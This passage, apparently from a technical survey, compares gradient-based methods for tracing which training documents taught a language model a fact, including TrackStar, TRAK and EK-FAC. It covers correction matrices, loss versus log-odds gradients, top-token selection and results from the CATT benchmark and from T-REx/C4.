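An example with three directions shows both problems. The first direction represents the template, the second the queried fact, and the third something unrelated. The training gradients have an average square of 1 in every direction, while the query gradients have average squares of 9, 0.1 and 0.0001. One query has the gradient $(3, 1, 0.05)$. The table gives the cosine between this gradient and those of three documents after each correction, with $\lambda=0.9$ for the mixture.

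| Document | Gradient | $R_{\text{train}}$ alone | $R_{\text{eval}}$ alone | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the template | (1, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| States the fact | (0.2, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated | (0, 0, 1) | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

With $R_{\text{train}}$ alone, the template document ranks first. With $R_{\text{eval}}$ alone, the unrelated document ranks first, because the correction multiplies the query's 0.05 by 100. In the mixture, $R_{\text{train}}$ keeps the third divisor from becoming too small, and the document that states the fact ranks first.

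With few queries, $R_{\text{eval}}$ may not be invertible. For instance, 400 queries span at most 400 of a block's 4,096 dimensions, and the matrix is zero along the rest.

To choose $\lambda$, Chang and colleagues list the singular values of $\lambda R_{\text{eval}}$ and $(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$ from largest to smallest and make the two lists cross at about the 1,000th value. If $s_{\text{eval}}$ and $s_{\text{train}}$ are the 1,000th values of the unweighted matrices, this gives

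$$\lambda=\frac{s_{\text{train}}}{s_{\text{train}}+s_{\text{eval}}}$$

About the top 1,000 of the 65,536 query directions (1.5%) then have more weight in the mixture than the training directions of the same rank. The count is approximate because the two matrices generally have different directions at each rank.

Chang and colleagues use $\lambda=0.90$ to search T-REx, a dataset of facts paired with sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, and $\lambda=0.99$ for C4, the web corpus on which they trained their models. By the formula, these values correspond to an $s_{\text{train}}$ of 9 and 99 times $s_{\text{eval}}$. C4 needs the larger $\lambda$ because its longer passages have larger gradients. Chang and colleagues tried only four values (0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999) and report that the two they chose also worked well in practice, so the experiments don't establish that 1,000 is the best number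 of directions. Bergson's *Trackstar* command also uses 1,000 by default, although its vectors can be much shorter. In a model with 24 linear layers and 256 numbers per layer, 1,000 directions would be 16% of the total.

The mixture reduces template matches but does not eliminate them. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after:", TrackStar's top proponent in C4 for the answer "Walt Disney" was a passage about Gerlaw City, which is "named after Robert Gerlaw".

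### Deciding in advance what is irrelevant

Correcting with $R_{\text{eval}}$ down-weights whatever the queries have in common. This is reasonable when the queries concern thousands of different facts and the user wants the source of each fact. But it would be a mistake for the simple arithmetic prompts that Chang and colleagues also traced, such as "5+5=". Those prompts share both a template and the arithmetic, so the correction could lower the ranking of the documents from which the model learned to add.

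The choice can also hide real causes. A model may answer "United States" partly because it was trained on many pages that list places by country, even if those pages never mention the place in question. A document's score for one query also depends on the other queries in the set, so tracing the same answer alongside different questions could produce different proponents even though the model and its training data haven't changed.

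Chang and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which directions to down-weight is somewhat subjective, which is partly why they used the ordinary $R$ for arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and story generation. They also note that $R_{\text{eval}}$ can come from any set of examples, not just the queries, and that this set defines what counts as less relevant. For example, one could fill the template with invented names to suppress the template without suppressing real facts.

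The mixture, like unit normalization, raised the tail-patch score, though only slightly. This is some evidence that the mixture doesn't hide real causes, but only for short factual answers.

### Answer format and task content

Templates are one case of a broader problem. Xia and colleagues argued that LESS selects examples that require the same reasoning as the target task, not just examples with similar surface features. This is hard to check on ordinary benchmarks, because tasks that test similar skills often share an answer format. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* separates skill from format by writing the same questions in different formats.

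The experiment uses five benchmarks, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science questions and predicting the output of code. It crosses them with seven answer formats in three classes:

- True/False and Yes/No judgments
- a choice of four options, labeled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d
- an answer written in JSON, a structured data format.

This produces 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss on the answer and projected it to 16,384 dimensions. They left out the parameters that represent and predict individual tokens, so that two datasets couldn't match just because their answers used the same tokens.

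They then averaged the cosines between all pairs of examples from two datasets. Noisy gradients lower this average even if the datasets have a common direction, so they divided it by a measure of each dataset's internal agreement:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

Here $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average cosine between datasets, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines between different questions within each dataset. If $\hat c(A,B) = 0.1$ and $c_A = c_B = 0.25$, the corrected value is 0.4.

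The corrected cosine between different benchmarks in the same answer format was about 0.4. Between versions of the same benchmark in formats from different classes, it was about 0, no higher than between datasets that shared neither task nor format class. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held from early pretraining checkpoints through later fine-tuning, so it isn't a side effect of teaching a model to follow instructions.

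Format clearly matters more than task in these comparisons, but task still has an effect. A dataset's corrected cosine with itself is 1 by construction, and changing the benchmark while keeping the format lowers it to about 0.4. The experiment mostly compares unrelated questions, since at most 64 of the 4,096 pairs for two versions of a benchmark can involve the same question. It therefore measures whether gradients reflect a kind of task, and provides little evidence about whether they can identify a particular fact.

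*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* also analyzes the examples that LESS selected for its three target benchmarks, as released by Xia and colleagues. A set of rules sorted the examples by answer format and matched human labels on 27 of 30 test cases. The table compares how common the target's own answer format is in the pool and in the selection. The last column is the reported pool share times the reported enrichment.

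| Target | Its answer format | Share of pool | Enrichment | Implied share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Written-out reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

LESS favors the target's format in every case, although option letters remain a tiny part of the MMLU selection. The change there is more visible in long answers, which fall from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection. The researchers acknowledge that this bias isn't necessarily harmful, because training on the right format can improve benchmark scores. But their evidence counts against the idea that the selected examples teach the same skill as the target.

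### Whether suppressing shared directions helps

The format experiment used plain cosines, without $V$ or $R$, so it doesn't test TrackStar's corrections, but it does suggest a limit to them. Shrinking the format's direction can lower the scores of documents that match only in format. It can help find the same content in another format only if some similarity remains to amplify, and the measured similarity between format classes was close to zero.

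*Preconditioner/loss comparison for removing unwanted signals* (davidoj, 2026) adds an experiment on a similar problem to EleutherAI's Bergson library. The experiment compares ways to match facts regardless of writing style. According to EleutherAI's *Experiment Walkthroughs*, the training set consists of short facts about people, 95% of them in Shakespearean style and 5% in pirate style. The queries are in pirate style, but the facts they ask about appear in training only in Shakespearean style, so a pirate-style training example is never the correct match.

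The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned with LoRA. EleutherAI gives approximate figures for how often the top-ranked example stated the right fact:

| Method | Correct fact ranked first |
|---|---|
| Plain cosine | under 1% |
| Curvature and style corrections alone | 1–2% |
| Query gradient from the answer only | 90% |
| Answer only, corrected with $R_{\text{train}}$ | 95% |
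| Plain cosine, query in Shakespearean style | 100% |

The corrections in the second row include $R_{\text{train}}$, $R_{\text{eval}}$, a mixture of the two, and a matrix built from the difference between the average pirate and Shakespearean gradients. The last one targets style explicitly but hardly helped, probably because style doesn't lie along one direction. Each rewritten fact has its own unusual words, and these can affect the gradient in ways an average over many facts doesn't capture.

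Adding the gradients of a pirate and a Shakespearean version of each query gave about 93% accuracy when one version matched the style of the training example, but less than 1% when neither did. EleutherAI concludes that the first sum worked because half of it was already in the right style, not because the styles cancelled out.

Bergson's experiment isn't an exact test of TrackStar, because it applies the whole inverse matrix to the query and leaves the training gradient uncorrected, whereas TrackStar applies half to each. The experiment also covers only one model and one set of artificial facts. Still, the gap between 2% and 90% is so large that the choice of tokens almost certainly matters more here than the choice of matrix.

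To get the answer-only gradient, the researchers rewrote each query as a plain question, such as "Where does Paul Tilmouth work?", and counted only the loss on the answer, "Siemens". TrackStar also counts only the loss on the completion. The format experiment counted only answer tokens too, but its answers were mostly labels such as "B" or "True", which carry almost no information about the question's content. Restricting the gradient to the answer seems to help when the answer contains the content of interest. For a multiple-choice query, replacing the option letter with the full text of the answer before computing the gradient may therefore work better.

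## Which token-level quantity to differentiate, and how to combine tokens

A user can restrict a query's gradient to the answer tokens, but nobody marks in advance which of a training document's tokens state the fact. Each token's weight in the document's gradient depends on the output function, which is the scalar one differentiates. The document's score also depends on how one combines the tokens.

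### Loss, target logit and log-odds

At each position, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to get probabilities. Let $y$ be the token that actually comes next, $z_y$ its logit and $p$ its probability. Researchers have tried differentiating three quantities:

- the loss, $L=-\log p$
- the target logit, $z_y$
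- the log-odds, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which some papers call the margin.

Solving the definition of $f$ for $p$ gives $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$. The loss is therefore a function of the log-odds alone:

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-f}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{df}=-\frac{e^{-f}}{1+e^{-f}}=-(1-p)$$

By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the model's parameters satisfy

$$\nabla L=(1-p)\,\nabla(-f)$$

For a single token, the loss and the negative log-odds have gradients in the same direction, but the loss gradient is $1-p$ times as long, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. At $p = 0.5$, the loss gradient is half as long as the log-odds gradient. At $p = 0.999$, it is a thousandth as long, so the token contributes almost nothing to the document's loss gradient.

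For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the two wrong tokens always share the remaining probability in a ratio of 3 to 1. The table gives the derivative of each quantity with respect to each logit.

| Quantity | Correct token | First wrong token | Second wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, $p=0.5$ | −0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Loss, $p=0.98$ | −0.02 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Negative log-odds, any $p$ | −1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
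| Negative target logit, any $p$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of the negative log-odds with respect to the logits always has a length between 1 and $\sqrt2$, however confident the model is.

The target logit does not reflect the logits of competing tokens. Adding the same number to every logit raises the target logit but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a document can score well on this measure without making the target token more likely.

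Park and colleagues chose the log-odds for TRAK because their method treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters. The loss fits that assumption poorly because it is a strongly curved function of the log-odds, flattening as the model becomes confident. Raising the log-odds from −8 to −4 lowers the loss by about 4, while raising them from 4 to 8 lowers it by less than 0.02.

### TRAK's conversion factor

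TRAK has to add that step back at the end. Training moves the parameters along the gradient of the loss, not of the log-odds, so a training example's effect on the model is its log-odds gradient multiplied by $dL/df$. The factor $1-p_i$ in TRAK's score comes from this derivative. Park and colleagues collect these factors in a diagonal matrix $Q$.

For an image classifier, each example has one prediction and one factor. A document has many predictions, and Park and colleagues add up the log-odds of all of them. Converting this sum to the loss correctly requires a separate factor for each token $t$:

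$$\nabla L=-\sum_t (1-p_t)\,\nabla f_t$$

TRAK instead uses one factor for the whole document, based on the average token probability $\bar p$:

$$-(1-\bar p)\sum_t \nabla f_t$$

*DsDm* (2024), which uses TRAK to select pretraining data for GPT-2-style models, also defines $Q$ with one entry per training example.

The two expressions agree if every token has the same probability, but otherwise they generally point in different directions. If a document has two tokens, which the model predicts with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the separate factors are 0.02 and 0.98, so the surprising token has 49 times the weight of the predictable one. The average probability is 0.5, so the single factor gives both tokens a weight of 0.5. The single factor can change the length of a document's gradient but not the relative weights of its tokens.

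Chang and colleagues tested both versions on their 8-billion-parameter model by searching T-REx's Wikipedia sentences for those that state a queried fact. With a factor for each token, the MRR was 0.122 and recall@10 was 0.194. With one factor per sentence, both scores fell to 0.001, the same MRR as their full version of TRAK. They found that the sentence-level factor ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 and had little effect on the results, so this version was close to using the log-odds gradient with no conversion.

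In another test, they compared the three output functions within TrackStar, with division by $\sqrt V$, an ordinary $R$ and unit normalization. This time they multiplied each token's gradient by its own $dL/df$.

| Output function | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87% |
| Log-odds | 0.293 | 0.403 | +0.87% |
| Target logit | 0.288 | 0.388 | +0.71% |

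Chang and colleagues conclude that the output function matters little and that the loss works slightly better than the others. But the loss and the log-odds were bound to score almost the same, because by the chain rule, the log-odds gradient times a token's own factor is the loss gradient. The first two rows are therefore the same calculation, and the difference of 0.002 must come from numerical error or a detail of the code. The comparison can't show how well the log-odds would do without the factor.

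Differentiating the target logit instead of the loss gives a different gradient, even after multiplying by $p-1$, because the loss also depends on the other tokens' logits. Leaving those logits out seems to hurt results slightly, mostly in the tail-patch score.

### A benchmark of invented facts

Yu and colleagues tested the log-odds without the factor. They built a benchmark called CATT, in which they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on made-up facts. The model can't have learned these facts in pretraining, so the correct sources are the documents that state them.

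In the first task, Function Bindings, each fact gives an invented function a constant output. For example, f7 returns v7 for every integer. Both names are new tokens the researchers add to the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, each about 140 words long, in seven genres, including tutorials, annotated tests and cheat sheets. The queries have the form "The output of f7(67) is", a phrasing the researchers kept out of these documents.

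A harder version adds one distractor for every real document. Each distractor is one line of about 12 tokens that uses the query's wording and ends in the same answer but is about a different function, as in "The output of g7(12) is v7".

The second task, Rule Routings, teaches rules for sorting everyday objects. Under one rule, luggage with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and all other luggage goes to the Cedar queue, regardless of other properties. A query describes an object in new words and with a combination of properties that didn't appear in training.

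The researchers vary the number of documents per fact, $N$, from 1 to 50, and use 50 facts in the main experiments. They average each result over up to three models trained on the data in different orders. They measure recall@N, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appear in the top $N$ results.

Existing gradient methods did badly. On Function Bindings, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50. Part of the drop came from compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976, recall at 50 documents was 0.51. The best of the other gradient methods was EK-FAC, an influence-function method that builds each layer's curvature matrix from two smaller ones. Its recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Grad-Dot, the plain dot product of gradients, averaged 0.07. With distractors, TRAK scored almost zero and EK-FAC averaged 0.06. BM25, the keyword method, averaged 1.00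 without distractors, 0.96 with them and 1.00 on Rule Routings.

### Leaving out the confidence factor

Yu and colleagues replaced each document's loss gradient with its negative log-odds gradient and changed nothing else. They still based the curvature estimates for EK-FAC and TrackStar on the loss, because training minimized the loss. They used log-odds for the queries in every condition, which can't affect the ranking. Each query has a single answer token, so the factor $1-p$ rescales all of that query's scores equally.

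On Function Bindings without distractors, this change alone raised Grad-Dot's average recall from 0.07 to 0.99 and EK-FAC's from 0.59 to 1.00. The scores of individual tokens suggest why. Yu and colleagues counted how often the answer token appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With the loss, its share of those tokens was 0.2 to 1.3 times its share of the whole document. With the log-odds, the ratio was 5 to 11. On Rule Routings, the loss favored the names of items, while the log-odds favored the names of the queues. One document that stated the queried rule rose from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12.

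These models trained on each document 4 to 200 times and memorized most of it. By the end of training, they predicted the answer token almost perfectly, so its loss gradient was close to zero. The largest remaining loss gradients came from tokens the models still couldn't predict, and in a text about a constant function, those aren't the tokens that state the constant.

The derivation of the one-step score doesn't justify leaving out the factor. If the model took one more step on the document, a token with a probability of 0.999 would contribute almost nothing. But the model had to learn that token at some point, and its loss gradient was large then. The finished model's log-odds gradient may be a substitute for that earlier loss gradient, if the gradient's direction hasn't changed much since.

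TracIn with eight checkpoints and the loss averaged only 0.21 on Function Bindings, compared with 1.00 for TracIn with log-odds. Summing over checkpoints should capture the earlier gradients directly, but the first checkpoint came an eighth of the way through training and the loss fell quickly, so the models may already have learned many of the facts by then.

For TRAK, which already uses log-odds gradients, the equivalent change is to drop the document-level $Q$. Without distractors, this barely changed TRAK's average recall, which went from 0.36 to 0.37. It mattered much more with distractors. The average of $1-p$ was 0.17 to 0.20 for distractors and 0.007 to 0.009 for the memorized documents, so $Q$ multiplied a distractor's score by about 20 times as much as a memorized document's. Removing $Q$ raised the average recall of the version with 126,976 numbers from 0.00 to 0.40. Applying the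 same document-level factor to other methods' log-odds scores lowered each method's recall with distractors to 0.02 or below.

### Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens

A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so its dot-product score splits into one score per token, with or without a curvature correction. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) uses such scores to measure the influence of single training tokens on a generated text. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) computes them with EK-FAC to color each training token by its influence on the whole completion.

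A token's score doesn't measure the effect of deleting the token, because the model's internal state at each position also depends on the preceding text. Deleting a function's name, for example, would change the gradients of every token after it.

Yu and colleagues ranked documents by the average of their $k$ highest token scores, usually with $k=10$, rather than by the sum or average of all of them. If a long document states the fact in only one sentence, its other tokens then don't dilute the score. This also limits the problem that Chang and colleagues saw in repetitive web pages, because a hundred weak matches can't outscore ten strong ones.

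In the clearest example, a model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact, Grad-Dot's recall was 0.01 with the loss and all tokens. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, using log-odds instead of the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The next table gives averages over different numbers of documents per fact, with 50 facts. The "all" columns average over every token in a document.

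| Task and method | Loss, all | Loss, top 10 | Log-odds, all | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function Bindings: Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Function Bindings: EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Function Bindings: TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| With distractors: Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors: EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| With distractors: TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
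| Rule Routings: Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Rule Routings: EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Rule Routings: TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The two changes together raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar, 72 for Grad-Dot, and between 35 and 72 for four other methods, averaged over all three tasks and all fact-set sizes. TrackStar's gain came mostly from Function Bindings without distractors.

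Without distractors, most of the improvement came from using the log-odds, and selecting tokens added little. With distractors, much of the benefit that makes selection seem essential comes from removing the bias toward short documents that averaging causes. The distractors are about a twentieth as long as the real documents, so averaging favors them. Summing the log-odds scores of all tokens instead of averaging them brought Grad-Dot to 0.85 and EK-FAC to 0.99 without selection.

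Selecting the highest scores can also introduce a length bias in the opposite direction. Suppose an irrelevant document's token scores are noise from a normal distribution. The ten highest of 100 scores then average about 1.7 standard deviations above zero, and the ten highest of 2,000 average about 2.9. A long irrelevant document therefore outscores a short one because it has more chances to produce high values. This problem can't show up on CATT, because the documents that state its facts all have similar lengths and the distractors are much shorter. It could matter in a web corpus with passages of up to 2,048 tokens.

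The average of the top ten also ignores negative scores in any document with at least ten positive ones. A page that supports an answer in one paragraph and contradicts it in another could rank as highly as one that only supports it.

The exact number of tokens kept, $k$, wasn't critical. Keeping three instead of ten gave similar results for most methods, and recall declined gradually as $k$ increased. Rule Routings worked best with a larger $k$, probably because its documents spread the evidence over more tokens. Without labeled documents, though, a user would have no direct way to choose $k$.

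Token selection is also harder to scale. The highest-scoring tokens depend on the query, so an index would need a vector for every token instead of one per document. Chang and colleagues' corpus has about 440 tokens per passage, so their 87-terabyte index would grow to roughly 38 petabytes. Yu and colleagues avoided storing token gradients by computing them while holding all the query gradients in memory. One run that scored 5,000 documents against 200 queries with EK-FAC and the plain gradient methods took 39 hours on a single A100 GPU. Making a shortlist with full-document scores and applying token selection only to that would take less compute, but the shortlist could miss the documents that token selection is supposed to find.

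### Cosine similarity after the change

Log-odds gradients remove one reason for unit normalization, since a document no longer has a large gradient simply because the model predicts it badly, but the document's length still affects its gradient norm. The full-document scores from Yu and colleagues show how much normalization still matters. The table uses log-odds throughout, with no token selection.

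| Task | Dot product, averaged tokens | Dot product, summed tokens | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function Bindings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| With distractors | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Rule Routings | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

When the documents have similar lengths, the cosine has no advantage over the dot product. With distractors, the cosine does better than the averaged dot product but worse than the summed one. TracIn also does better with cosines than with averaged dot products when there are distractors, scoring 0.72 versus 0.06. Summing favors long documents, which are the correct ones in this benchmark, so the cosine could do better than the summed dot product on a corpus with long, irrelevant pages.

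Normalization combines badly with token selection. Yu and colleagues divided TrackStar's scores by the norm of the whole document's gradient even when they scored only ten tokens. With distractors, selecting tokens lowered TrackStar's recall from 0.18 to 0.13. They suspect, but didn't check, that the divisor favors short documents. The explanation makes sense, because a long document's summed gradient includes hundreds of tokens that don't count toward the score. Dividing by the norm of the selected tokens' gradient would avoid this mismatch, but they didn't try it.

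Their TrackStar also leaves out two parts of the original method. They had no saved optimizer state, so they didn't divide by $\sqrt V$, and they didn't mix query gradients into $R$. That mixing is meant to suppress a template shared by the queries, which the distractors imitate, so the complete method might handle the distractors better.

### Removing documents and retraining

CATT assumes that a document is a correct source if it states the fact. But a distractor might still influence the answer, since it trains the model to produce the same answer token after almost the same words. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested whether the highest-ranked documents affect the model, using FTRACE-TREx, the benchmark of facts and Wikipedia sentences on which Park and colleagues had run their removal test.

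They fine-tuned mT5-small (300 million parameters) on 1.56 million examples with a missing word or phrase to fill in, then chose 50 facts that the model had learned from this training. For each method, they removed the documents it ranked highest for these facts, retrained the model with eight random seeds, and compared its accuracy with that of models retrained on all the data. The largest removal was 11,522 documents, about 230 per fact. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy in percentage points.

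| Method | Original score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 23 |

The only change to TRAK was removing $Q$. TRAK has no top-ten version because its dense projection doesn't keep the tokens separate. Removing the documents that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy by 15 points, and removing every document labeled as stating one of the facts lowered it by 9. All three gradient methods thus found more influential documents than BM25 once they used the log-odds without a confidence factor.

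The improvement depends on the number of documents removed. With 2,000 removals (40 per fact), TRAK's drop rose from 9 to 13 points, with a standard error of 3 on each figure. The large gain at 11,522 removals therefore comes more from documents far down the ranking than from the first few that a user would read.

The starting point for TRAK is also unusually low. Park and colleagues reported a drop of 34% for the same method, but they averaged the scores of ten models instead of using one. They also removed a different number of documents and measured the drop from an assumed accuracy of 100%. Yu and colleagues found that models retrained on all the data answered only 86% of the 50 facts correctly, so measuring from 100% would count part of the ordinary variation between runs as an effect of removal. Their results don't show whether dropping $Q$ would help the ten-model version as much.

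Some of the documents found with the log-odds scores were general rather than specific to one fact. Removing them also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, by 8 points for Grad-Dot and 15 for EK-FAC. Yu and colleagues think these documents teach the usual pattern of answers for a relation, such as which kinds of words can follow a question about a person's occupation. The drop on the 50 chosen facts was still about three times as large, and accuracy on facts about other relations hardly changed.

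Selecting the top ten tokens instead of using all of them made little difference here, changing the accuracy drop by 2 to 4 points for EK-FAC and by −6 to 3 points for Grad-Dot. These training targets are short and the researchers counted only the loss on the answer, so there was less irrelevant text to exclude.

### Fine-tuning and pretraining

Yu and colleagues found that log-odds gradients did better than loss gradients in nearly every comparison. Chang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because they failed with one factor per sentence, which amounted to ranking documents by log-odds gradients.

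How well the models had memorized the documents could explain this difference. A factor between 0.6 and 1.0 means that Chang and colleagues' model gave the tokens of a T-REx sentence an average probability of at most 0.4. In CATT, the average for the real documents was above 0.99. When a model has memorized a text, it predicts even the tokens that state the fact with high probability, so they contribute little to the loss gradient. In ordinary text it hasn't memorized, the tokens it predicts confidently are mostly word endings, common phrases and grammatical words, which carry little information about any particular fact. The factor $1-p$ then reduces noise, and leaving it out gives words like "of" and "the" as much weight as a name.

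Chang and colleagues also searched many more candidates, 19.6 million sentences compared with at most 5,000 documents in CATT's main experiments. Within CATT, a larger set of facts can make the task harder. On Rule Routings with ten documents per rule, EK-FAC's recall with log-odds and the top ten tokens fell from 0.78 with 25 rules to 0.56 with 100. Chang and colleagues also left out unit normalization in the failing version, which accounts for part of its low score.

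Fine-tuning on CATT changed the models in ways that pretraining wouldn't. The original Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.5% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of multiple-choice questions, while the three fine-tuned models tested, one for each version of the task, scored between 19.7% and 33.9%. Chang and colleagues' model made only two passes over its pretraining corpus, so it should have memorized far less of it, although it may have learned the most common facts and heavily repeated passages just as well. Log-odds gradients might help most with those facts and passages.

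CATT's queries also have only one answer token, so they can't show how using the log-odds would affect tracing for longer answers. For instance, after the model reads "Walt", it probably predicts "Disney" with near certainty. A loss gradient for the answer "Walt Disney" would then come almost entirely from "Walt", while a log-odds gradient would give both words similar weight. Weighting them similarly might help find documents about the right person, or it might mostly find documents that contain the name.

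## Fact tracing over a whole pretraining corpus: the TrackStar experiments

CATT's main experiments rank at most 5,000 documents, while a pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions. Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar at that scale in a paper at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They searched the whole pretraining corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model, and removed TrackStar's corrections in turn to see which ones mattered.

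### Models, facts and candidate passages

Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, which has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They trained each model on the corpus twice, in the same order, over 187,000 steps. Most of the results are for the largest model.

The queries come from T-REx, whose facts are triples such as (Carleton College, country, USA). After discarding ambiguous cases, the researchers had 1.2 million facts covering 97 relations. They wrote a template for each relation, so this triple becomes the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The three models, from smallest to largest, completed 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of these prompts correctly.

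The tracing experiments use a sample of 5,415 facts. Facts were divided into six groups by the number of C4 passages that mention both of their entities, and up to 1,000 were drawn from each group. The sampling also limited how many facts could share an answer and how many could be ones that all three models got wrong. As a result, the 8-billion-parameter model answers about 71% of the sample correctly, so the experiments mostly trace facts that the model knows.

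The experiments use two sets of candidates. The first contains 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with an average of 2.5 sentences per fact labeled as stating it. The models didn't train on this set as such, although some of its sentences may also appear in C4. The second set is C4 itself, which contains the text the models trained on.

Recall@10 here is the share of facts with at least one correct candidate in the top ten. The tail-patch score is the average change in the answer's probability after one training step on a top-ten candidate. Each of the ten candidates gets its own step, starting from the final model. A score of +0.90% means an average rise of 0.90 percentage points, for example from 30% to 30.9%.

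Besides BM25, the comparison includes Gecko, a text-embedding model that turns each text into 768 numbers and doesn't use the traced model either.

### The corrections one by one

The table gives the results for the Wikipedia sentences. Here "R" is the ordinary autocorrelation matrix, and "mixed R" also includes the query gradients.

| Method | Tail-patch score | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
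| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | +0.41% | 0.592 | 0.773 |
| Gecko | +0.31% | 0.620 | 0.794 |
| TRAK | −0.02% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Dot product, no correction | +0.35% | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| Unit normalization | +0.65% | 0.266 | 0.358 |
| Unit normalization and V | +0.71% | 0.300 | 0.413 |
| Unit normalization and R | +0.85% | 0.290 | 0.399 |
| Unit normalization, V and R | +0.87% | 0.295 | 0.406 |
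| TrackStar (unit normalization, V and mixed R) | +0.90% | 0.365 | 0.496 |

Chang and colleagues point out in their conference slides that several rows resemble earlier methods. The uncorrected dot product is close to TracIn with a single checkpoint. Unit normalization with $V$ resembles LESS and the early fact-tracing work of Akyürek and colleagues. Unit normalization with $R$ corresponds to LoGra, a 2024 method that also uses two-sided projection.

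The uncorrected dot product finds a labeled sentence for 11.4% of the facts, whereas ten random sentences would include a correct one for only about one fact in 800,000. Adding unit normalization makes the largest improvement in the table, quadrupling the MRR and nearly doubling the tail-patch score.

Adding $V$ or $R$ to unit normalization improves retrieval by similar amounts, 0.034 and 0.024 in MRR. $R$ has a larger effect on the model, raising the tail-patch score by 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for $V$. Once $R$ is in place, adding $V$ raises the MRR by 0.005 and the tail-patch score by 0.02 points, so the optimizer correction contributes little here beyond what $R$ provides. This suggests that tracing a released model without its optimizer state loses little, though the table has no row for mixed $R$ without $V$.

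The table has no error bars, but each reciprocal rank lies between 0 and 1, so with 5,415 queries the standard error of an MRR is at most about 0.007. The MRRs of 0.290, 0.295 and 0.300 are therefore too close to rank with confidence, while the gains from unit normalization and mixed R are much larger than the standard error.

Mixed $R$ raises the MRR by 0.070 and recall@10 by 0.090, but the tail-patch score by only 0.03 points. It mainly reorders the influential sentences, ranking those that state the fact higher. Because mixed $R$ requires a collection of queries that share a format, the results with ordinary $R$, including an MRR of 0.295, are a more realistic guide for a user with one isolated question.

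The wording of the prompts matters about as much as this last correction. Chang and colleagues repeated the test with shorter templates such as "[name] was born in", and TrackStar's MRR fell to 0.331. With templates that don't begin with the subject, such as "The birthplace of [name] is", it fell to 0.299. BM25's MRR stayed between 0.592 and 0.617. With every set of templates, TrackStar's tail-patch score was still at least twice BM25's.

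### Why TRAK succeeds among 300 distractors and fails among millions

TRAK's MRR of 0.001 is far below the 0.42 that Park and colleagues reported for fact tracing, probably because earlier studies ranked the correct sentences against only about 300 distractors per query. When Chang and colleagues recreated that easier setting, their version of TRAK reached 0.401, so a broken implementation probably doesn't explain the gap.

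A larger candidate set can produce such a drop by itself. Suppose a method scores a correct sentence higher than 99% of the irrelevant ones. Among 300 distractors, about three outrank it, so it comes fourth, with a reciprocal rank of 0.25. Among 19.6 million sentences, about 196,000 outrank it, and its reciprocal rank is practically zero. To do well on the full set, a method must avoid even very rare false matches.

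The size of the set doesn't fully explain TRAK's lower score, because the uncorrected dot product reaches 0.064 on the same full set. Chang and colleagues attribute TRAK's result mainly to its single confidence factor per sentence and its lack of unit normalization.

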